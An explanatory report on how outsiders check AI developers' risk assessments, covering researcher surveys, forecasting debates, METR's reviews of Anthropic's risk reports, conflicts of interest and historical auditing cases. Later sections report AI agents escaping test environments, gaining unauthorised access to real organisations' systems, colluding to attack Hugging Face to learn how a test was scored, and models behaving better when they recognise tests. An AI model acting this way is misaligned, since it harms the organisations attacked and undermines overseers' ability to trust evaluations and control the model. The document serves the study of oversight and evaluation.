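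Newspapers often quote a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which half of 2,778 AI researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part because several questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the survey didn't specify how the extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who co-led the work, replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers are concerned, and that at least one survey should cover this.

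About 20,000 people received an invitation, so roughly 14% answered. Nobody knows whether the rest are less worried or just busier.

The same survey shows how much definitions matter. Its median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that the later date also requires companies to adopt the technology. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and an occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so wording probably accounts for most of the 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording the question while keeping the same definition can move the date by ten to fifteen years.

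An assessment team can easily test its experts' estimates by asking half of the experts for a percentage and half for odds. If the answers differ a lot, the experts don't have a settled estimate.

### Builders judging their own work

People who use AI to write software can misjudge whether it helps them. In 2025, METR tested this with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

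METR also asked outside economists and machine-learning specialists for predictions, and they did no better. Both groups expected AI to save almost 40% of the time.

The result no longer describes current AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says newer models do speed programmers up, but that the study can no longer measure by how much. Some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to work without AI. The remaining tasks were the ones where AI helped least, so the measured gain was too small. Many programmers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task takes.

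The finding about self-knowledge still holds. The programmers had no product to sell and had just done the work, yet they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. This matters for the threat model in which AI speeds up AI research, because AI developers often rely on what their staff say about the speedup, as Anthropic did when it surveyed employees for its risk report.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

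People inside an organisation that builds a technology may disagree about its risks. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end with the loss of the shuttle and crew. He reported answers from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

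The shuttles flew 135 times before they retired in 2011, and two were lost. At the engineers' 1 in 100, the expected number of losses is 1.35. At the managers' figure, the chance of losing even one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{135} \approx 0.00135$$

or about 1 in 740.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying because cold weather might stiffen the rubber seals. A senior manager told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the launch, and a seal failed.

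The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the records, found that the engineers had also seen damaged seals on earlier flights and had gradually come to accept the damage as normal. Their estimates were better than the managers', but the same successful flights had reassured both groups.

A single company-wide risk estimate could hide a disagreement as large as NASA's. Whoever commissions the assessment can ask the people who ran the tests and the people who approve the release to write down their estimates before they talk to each other. A tenfold or greater difference is worth knowing about even if nobody can say which estimate is right.

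### The chance that the argument is wrong

NASA's managers had a calculation behind their confidence, and the calculation was bad. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which they wrote partly about fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

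$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Most safety arguments only give the first probability, $P(X \mid A)$, which is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound.

Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe from its model is 1 in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total is

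$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011$$

or about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the developer's figure. If the developer improves its calculation until the answer is 1 in a billion, the total falls only to about 1 in 100,000. If instead someone checks the argument and halves the chance of a mistake, the total falls to about 1 in 167,000. Once the headline number is very small, checking the argument is worth more than refining it.

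Doubt about an argument has much less effect on high estimates of risk than on low ones. If an argument gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, and there is an even chance that it's wrong and the true figure is 0.1%, the overall probability is still about 5%. Showing that an alarming argument is shaky therefore doesn't usually show that the risk is negligible.

The formula's weakness is that the reviewer has to guess both new numbers. Someone other than the person who wrote the argument should make these guesses. Superforecasters may be useful for this because they can ask how often similar arguments have failed without understanding every step.

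### Should governments use extinction probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they have no objection to people making such forecasts for research, but they are concerned about governments using a number nobody can justify to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the release of models that anyone can download.

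They see only three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but no such theory exists for AI. Otherwise the forecaster has to rely on judgement, and judgements in the tournament differed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

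Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks, so even a good one is a limited reason to trust someone's judgement of them. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

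Those figures are so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a chance below 1%. By a similar calculation, the Brier score would then need about 800 questions about such events, or about 80,000 questions of all kinds. A simpler check needs even fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the 1% was probably too high, because if it were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

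So we can in principle detect when forecasters exaggerate small risks. But that doesn't show the extinction forecasts are reliable, because skill with 300 ordinary unlikely events may not carry over to an event unlike any of them. This is the stronger part of the objection, and the tournament supports it, since short-run accuracy gave the institute no evidence of who was right about the long run.

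Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages high guesses, because it gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose. The case for that preference looks weaker now that the 38 questions have resolved, because the superforecasters did worse on AI.

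One good reply, from a reader of the essay, is that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they know that. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked for policies that also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in advance by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a principle about government, and someone who thinks the danger is great could reasonably reject it.

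People who run forecasting projects reply that numbers make disagreement easier to discuss, since "I think AI is dangerous" could mean a 1% or a 50% chance of doom. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her estimate was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same story as evidence that policymakers don't understand the numbers.

As a compromise, Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, just as governments plan for a terrorist attack without agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts of how the risk would change under different decisions. Another reader of the essay doubts this is possible for AI, because companies make their products more controllable as part of ordinary business, so there is no clear picture of a world without safety work to compare with.

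Both sides accept forecasts about nearer, more definite outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, and Narayanan co-wrote the standing panel's white paper. The invented company's claim about hospitals is this kind of forecast. Hospital records could contradict "three more successful attacks a year" within a couple of years, provided the company publishes the claim with a date and the reasoning behind the 1 in 200.

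## Checking a developer's assessment from outside

Once the invented company publishes its figure of "three more successful attacks a year" and the reasoning behind it, people outside the company can check that reasoning for mistakes.

To find out who is best at checking a developer's assessment, a researcher could give the same evidence to engineers, statisticians and policy analysts and compare the mistakes each group found. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI risk. The nearest thing is a small set of cases in which a developer published an assessment of its own systems and an outsider published a review of it. METR's *Updates* page lists five such reviews since October 2025, all of reports by Anthropic.

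### A claim about automated research

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that May, examines the argument. Anthropic concentrated on AI research because it understands that field best, and it treated automation there as an early sign of automation in other sciences. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and therefore could not automate AI research. It concluded that the risk from automated research of any kind must be very low.

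Tests would normally support the claim about the entry-level job, but Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that they no longer showed the limits of its abilities. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

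Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest answer on the form, "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, and the other five chose something higher. Anthropic messaged those five directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Its report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

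METR's original review lists nine faults. The ratings below are METR's, and the last column is a judgement about what a reviewer would need to know to spot each fault:

| Fault | METR's rating | What it takes to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "below 50%" | Significant | Survey design |
| Staff are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Survey research, ideally on programmers |
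| A missing answer became a no | Significant | Checking the count against the answers |
| No argument that AI research gives early warning for other sciences | Significant | Logic to see the gap, biology and other sciences to fill it |
| No allowance for AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it | Significant | Knowledge of how AI research works |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the answer the company wanted | Minor | Survey design |
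| Only people who gave worrying answers got follow-up questions | Minor | Survey design |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Basic statistics |
| The report left out the word "modest" when it described the tool improvements | Minor | Comparing the report with the form |

Most of these are errors of inference that a careful social scientist who had never trained a model could have found. The worst is that the answer options are too broad. Someone who thinks there is a 45% chance ticks the same box as someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance, so 16 ticks in that box can't show that a risk is very low. METR suggested adding "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

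The small sample matters less than it seems to. If 15 people picked at random all say "unlikely", the largest share of the whole staff that could plausibly disagree, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

or 18%. With 150 answers the figure would drop to 2%. But a bigger sample would only give a better measure of what the staff believe, and they could all be wrong. METR doubted that they were good judges because of its own trial, in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

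The fault that clearly takes technical knowledge to spot is the neglect of partial automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research, no researcher would have a drop-in replacement, yet AI could improve far faster than before. So Anthropic could have been right about everything it asked its staff and still have missed the danger it was worried about.

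METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, for reasons not in Anthropic's report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating any important science. With only the report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. A statistician without METR's test results could have shown that the argument was weak, but would have had much less basis to judge whether the risk was low.

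Some of METR's extra evidence came from the months after the release, so it couldn't have supported the decision to release. The review also didn't cover stronger models. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic first had models of its more powerful Mythos class in February, the same month as the report.

METR called none of the nine faults "critical", a rating it reserves for faults that make it disagree with the main conclusion, but this doesn't show that the argument was basically sound. METR says that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the faults critical if the answers hadn't satisfied it.

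### The other four reviews

Two of the other reviews cover sabotage, Anthropic's term for a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The remaining two cover parts of the August 2026 report.

| What Anthropic claimed | METR's verdict | Main kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot: the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed that the risk is low | Technical: the model might pursue bad aims without spelling them out in its written reasoning |
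| February 2026: the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed, but would have been less sure without weeks of public use | Both: the model may recognise tests as tests, and a staff survey was the main evidence for the limits of its abilities |
| February 2026: the risk from automated research is very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | Mostly inference |
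| August 2026: the risk from misalignment is low | Agreed that the risk is low | Methodology |
| August 2026: the risk from automated research is low, and models have not reached the warning threshold | Agreed that the risk is low, but thought it plausible that models had crossed the threshold | Technical: how to measure the pace of progress |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* to learn how to make a written case that the company's models were safe enough, which its policy would one day require. An internal team and METR both reviewed the drafts. Bowman and colleagues say the work led them to revise their threat models substantially and to support changes in how the company trains its models.

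METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says in a footnote that an earlier version listed 17 minor faults and 6 significant ones. The published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them in the meantime. Reviews are meant to prompt such fixes, but the published version therefore understates how much was wrong with the developer's first attempt. The first draft is better evidence of how well a developer reasons without help. METR published two versions of each of its reviews of the February 2026 reports, one assessing the report as first received and the other allowing for Anthropic's expected corrections.

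One of the faults in the pilot was a technical claim that failed on logic. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to carry out complex schemes, partly because users could easily trick it into ignoring its rules. METR replied that being easy to trick has almost no bearing on whether a model can do difficult work.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, raises two main objections. The first concerns Anthropic's finding of no sign of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. Many of Anthropic's tests used artificial situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR had also seen mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. The second objection is that Anthropic had little evidence, apart from a small staff survey, of what the model couldn't do.

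During the review, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its own experiments was flawed and had probably exaggerated the model's skill at carrying out hidden tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but also slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. It is good practice for readers to make the same adjustment when they learn that a long report contains an error.

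The two reviews of the August report differ greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. To review the section on automated research, METR spent eleven weeks on the company's data, including unreleased models' scores, and interviewed the company's staff.

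The dispute is about a threshold Anthropic has set for itself, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely by the time it reaches that threshold. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of progress higher than the company's published figure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of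 1.5 to 2.8. The company had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before. METR's was higher because it counted newer models that were not yet on sale, so an outsider with access only to the public models would have missed the difference.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the warning threshold, though the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These conclusions are consistent because the threshold exists to trigger precautions before the danger arrives. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a stronger reading from Ajeya Cotra of METR, that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

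Staff opinion came up again, this time pointing the other way. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a company equally faster. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the whole job would go only about twice as fast:

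$$\frac{1}{0.45 + 0.55/12} \approx 2.0$$

METR was therefore as sceptical of staff opinions that made AI look more dangerous as of those that made it look safer, which is a reason to trust METR's judgement.

METR's work is harder for readers to judge because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speedup would have helped others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

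METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating all five times. This could be because Anthropic's ratings were right or because METR was reluctant to upset a company that gives it access voluntarily. The faults METR reported are better evidence than its verdicts, because a reviewer who wanted to please the company would have little reason to publish them.

### Why one rating went up

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in its August *Risk Report* (2026) because of cybersecurity incidents, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

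The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes this to a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The gap had lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it.

Both ratings rose because the company learned something new about its own systems. Raising them was the right response, but it also suggests that the February ratings were too confident. Someone reviewing the February reasoning would have had trouble showing this, because they were working largely from what the company knew. METR came closest in March, when it suspected that Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways nobody had detected. METR did not review the February sections on weapons, and it says it lacks the expertise to judge whether AI will automate research in such fields.

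### Incidents that the first search missed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each of the three incidents, a Claude model doing a hacking exercise had reached the real internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems.

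Anthropic later reported a fourth attack, carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Opus 4.6. The company explained that it had picked out about 141,000 transcripts in which a model could have had internet access, and had used AI agents to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, including the one that contained this attack.

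Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic itself found the missing transcripts, because METR was going to review its records. People who have to hand over a complete set of records must first work out what a complete set includes, and Anthropic's staff had apparently not done that for their own search. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that an outside review can be useful before the reviewer has read anything.

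By the end of March, Anthropic had called the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 very low, and METR had agreed, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. At the time, neither organisation knew about the fourth incident, an attack in January. METR's remark was still accurate, since the attack happened in testing and involved an earlier version.

Anthropic also corrected its reading of the first three. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet they had reached was a simulation. After more work, including experiments in which it changed the evidence a model saw and observed what the model did next, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude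 believed based on what Claude said it believed.

People who know language models as well as anyone made that error of inference. Historians and detectives routinely treat a statement about someone's motives as one piece of evidence among several. Training in machine learning doesn't usually teach this, though it does help in designing the experiments that exposed the mistake.

The corrected account also comes from Anthropic. The company has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently for at least eight weeks, and has allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

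### The Hugging Face break-in

METR had already looked into the larger case at OpenAI. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a list of the questions an outside investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might need. In August it published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been in contact, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

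Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, this work mostly involved establishing facts. Counting the agents requires access to the records and people who can read them. Working out a motive requires the caution that Anthropic lacked in July, and METR's conclusion about motive is suitably tentative. About 500 of the agents that were in contact did not join, and knowing why would help in building a threat model for the next test.

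The reviewers also had to explain the case to people who could act on it, so they needed someone who could write for legislators as well as people who could read logs well. In September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the break-in to the US Senate.

### The reactor study and its reviewers

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of its methods to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study broke each possible accident into smaller events, gave each event a probability and combined the probabilities. If a pump fails 1 time in 100 and so does its backup, both fail 1 time in 10,000, as long as nothing such as a flood can disable them together. According to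 the study's summary for the public, an accident at any of 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a falling meteorite was.

After years of criticism, the Commission appointed a review group in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The members included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had criticised the study, and Walter Loewenstein of the electricity industry's research institute. The group reported in September 1978 that the method was sound and that the Commission should use it more. They couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were confident that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. They also found the study very hard to follow and its summary a poor description of the contents.

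In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. In March a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and the operators misread what was happening. Lewis's group had complained that regulators paid too little attention to small leaks and human error.

The Lewis group accepted the method of the assessment it reviewed but doubted the number. In May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's number but doubted how Anthropic had reached it. Both found that the assessors had claimed more certainty than their evidence allowed. The Lewis group had advantages that METR lacks, because a regulator had appointed it and had to respond to its findings, and its members came from different sides of the dispute.

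The technical comparison is limited because, as Jackson and colleagues note, the nuclear method assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Pumps and valves fail in a fairly small number of ways, but a general-purpose AI model works in situations nobody has listed, and its failures may not be visible in its output. A reviewer who checks every probability in an AI risk report may therefore miss a danger the report doesn't list. Anthropic's claim that its eight misalignment pathways cover the important dangers is probably the one that most needs a reviewer from outside the company's usual circle.

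### One volunteer and one reviewer

All five pairs come from one developer, which volunteered. A company that publishes 186 pages about its own risks and lets outsiders criticise them is probably not typical, so the faults in its reports may be milder than those in assessments nobody publishes. A few outside assessments cover other developers. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, which anyone can download, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

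METR also acknowledges how much it has to take on trust. It wrote that in the 2025 review it had assumed Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. METR learned of the missing survey answer from Anthropic, and a dishonest company could have kept quiet about it.

METR wrote all the reviews, so we can't tell whether other outsiders would notice the same things. Its earlier trial with programmers had made it unusually likely to distrust a staff survey. A biologist reading the same February report might have spent longer on the claim that AI research gives early warning for other sciences, which METR mostly did not address.

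Reviews are also slow compared with AI development. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's verdict on its automated-research section came 113 days later. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At twice the old pace, 113 days bring as much progress as more than seven months used to.

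The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, can order an outside review of the whole risk report. Mowshowitz noted in August that the Trust had not done so. The August report includes a review of its misalignment section, but Claude wrote that review, so it is hardly an outside opinion on Claude's safety.

### How a workshop would divide the work

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* came out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance, and deals mainly with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Jackson and colleagues list roles and responsibilities among their open questions, and say they aimed to clarify such questions, not to answer them. The workshop therefore offers only an outline of how to divide the work.

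The outline is based on the view that progress depends on people building quantitative models of how harm could happen and on independent evaluators checking those models. Developers also have to disclose what they know in tiers, with more detail for some readers than for others, and institutions have to keep the models up to date over the years. Jackson and colleagues add that the question of who builds and who checks a risk model can't be cleanly separated from technical questions about its design.

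In the hospital example, the company might publish the estimate of three more attacks a year and the steps that lead to it. An independent reviewer would also see the test records and the reasoning behind the 1 in 200 figure, and a government body might see the details that would help criminals. A lasting institution would revise the figure of 2,000 amateurs as new crime reports came in, since a company about to release its next model has little reason to keep correcting the estimate for the old one, and a reviewer on an eight-week agreement won't be there to do it.

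## Dealing with conflicts of interest

METR depends on a company that it judges, and most others who know enough to assess AI risk also stand to gain or lose something from the assessment.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) borrows a definition from work on professional ethics. A person has a conflict of interest if someone relies on their judgement and they have an interest that tends to make it less reliable than usual. The interest may be money, a loyalty or a worry. A person can have a conflict without giving in to it, as when a tester who owns shares in the invented company still reports a dangerous result.

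### Kinds of conflict

Conflicts from salary and shares are the easiest to find. Suppose a company's tester owns $400,000 of its shares, and delaying a release would cut the share price by a fifth. An honest report that delays the release would then cost the tester $80,000. Leaving the company doesn't always remove the conflict. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former staff who become outside assessors usually can't sell their shares for some time.

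Commercial pressure falls on whole organisations. A developer wants to release on time, and a consulting firm wants to keep selling other services to the client it is judging. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while it audited Enron's accounts, and it looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared. Accenture now has evaluators inside Anthropic and a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, but had split from it before Enron collapsed.)

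Reputation matters most to people who have taken a public position. A professor who has said for ten years that AI can't reason will find it painful to report that it can, and so will an activist who has to report that a feared model is harmless.

An evaluator's hope of working for a developer is very hard to detect, because people don't declare jobs they haven't applied for. Koivula and Tlaie compare evaluators who later join a developer to regulators who move to the firms they used to oversee.

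Needing access to models creates a conflict of interest even when no money changes hands. Adan and colleagues note that developers decide who may study their models, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. METR has been unusually open about its conflicts. For one project, it disclosed that its work on unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with staff at those companies.

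The last kind of conflict is commitment to a cause, such as preventing human extinction or keeping software free for anyone to modify. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain than financial ones. An evaluator can sell shares or withdraw from a case, but can't give up a belief in the same way.

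The table applies these kinds to each group. The entries are judgements about people's positions, and plenty of individuals resist the pull.

| Group | Strongest conflicts | Where the verdict may lean |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | Pay, shares, the release date, pride in the work | Towards "safe", although a frightening ability also advertises the model |
| Academic researchers | Industry grants and computers, hopes of an industry job, positions already published | Towards the funder's favourite topics, or whatever the researcher said last time |
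| Policy analysts | An employer or donor with a position on regulation | Towards what the organisation already recommends |
| Philosophers | A reputation built on one argument, grants from donors with a cause | Towards the scenario they are known for |
| Independent evaluators | Access, repeat contracts, friendships, donors with a cause | Towards mildness because of access, towards alarm because of donors |
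| Government testers | Ministers who want the AI industry to grow, better-paid jobs in industry | Towards the policy of the day |
| The public | Work that AI threatens, products that people enjoy | Either way |

### Shared funders

Evaluators and policy analysts who refuse industry money often get funding from the same donor, Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It recommends grants mostly on behalf of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), a newsletter article, estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30% to 40% of the funding the article could trace. The total is doubtful because the article later gives the same figure for Coefficient Giving's spending on all causes.

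Individual grants are easier to confirm. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $22.7 million in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025 on its *Funders* page. Coefficient Giving also supports AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits of AI. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), AVERI's other backers include Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. Both would benefit from more audits. These interests don't make Brundage's case for audits wrong, but a reader who finds an evaluator, a forecaster and a policy paper in agreement should check whether one donor funds all of them.

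A shared funder may also have ties to a developer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that this affected any grant. The article also looks at SaferAI, which scores companies on safety. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment in Anthropic. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but has lowered its score three times. Neither fact shows whether SaferAI is biased, since Anthropic may be the best of a poor group.

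### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on paying auditors took place among factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to file a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited three times to measure smoke and waste water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

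They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to a random 20% of the places auditors had measured, and took the same readings again.
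- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Many auditors had probably measured very little, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly.

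Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the old system's problem wasn't just that it attracted liars. Plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out. A later summary by Duflo and colleagues puts the reduction in pollution at 28%. The state adopted the reforms in January 2015.

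The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. If auditors get a generous fixed fee but nobody checks their work, a plant can still bribe them. If someone checks their work but plants still hire them, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

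Gujarat also had advantages that AI assessment lacks. The regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of these plants in the year before the study, so a bad report could have serious consequences. A second team could also return to the same chimney ten days later and get the true reading. Another group can similarly try to reproduce an AI model's test score, but it has no measurement to check the judgement that the invented model raises criminals' success rate to 1 in 200.

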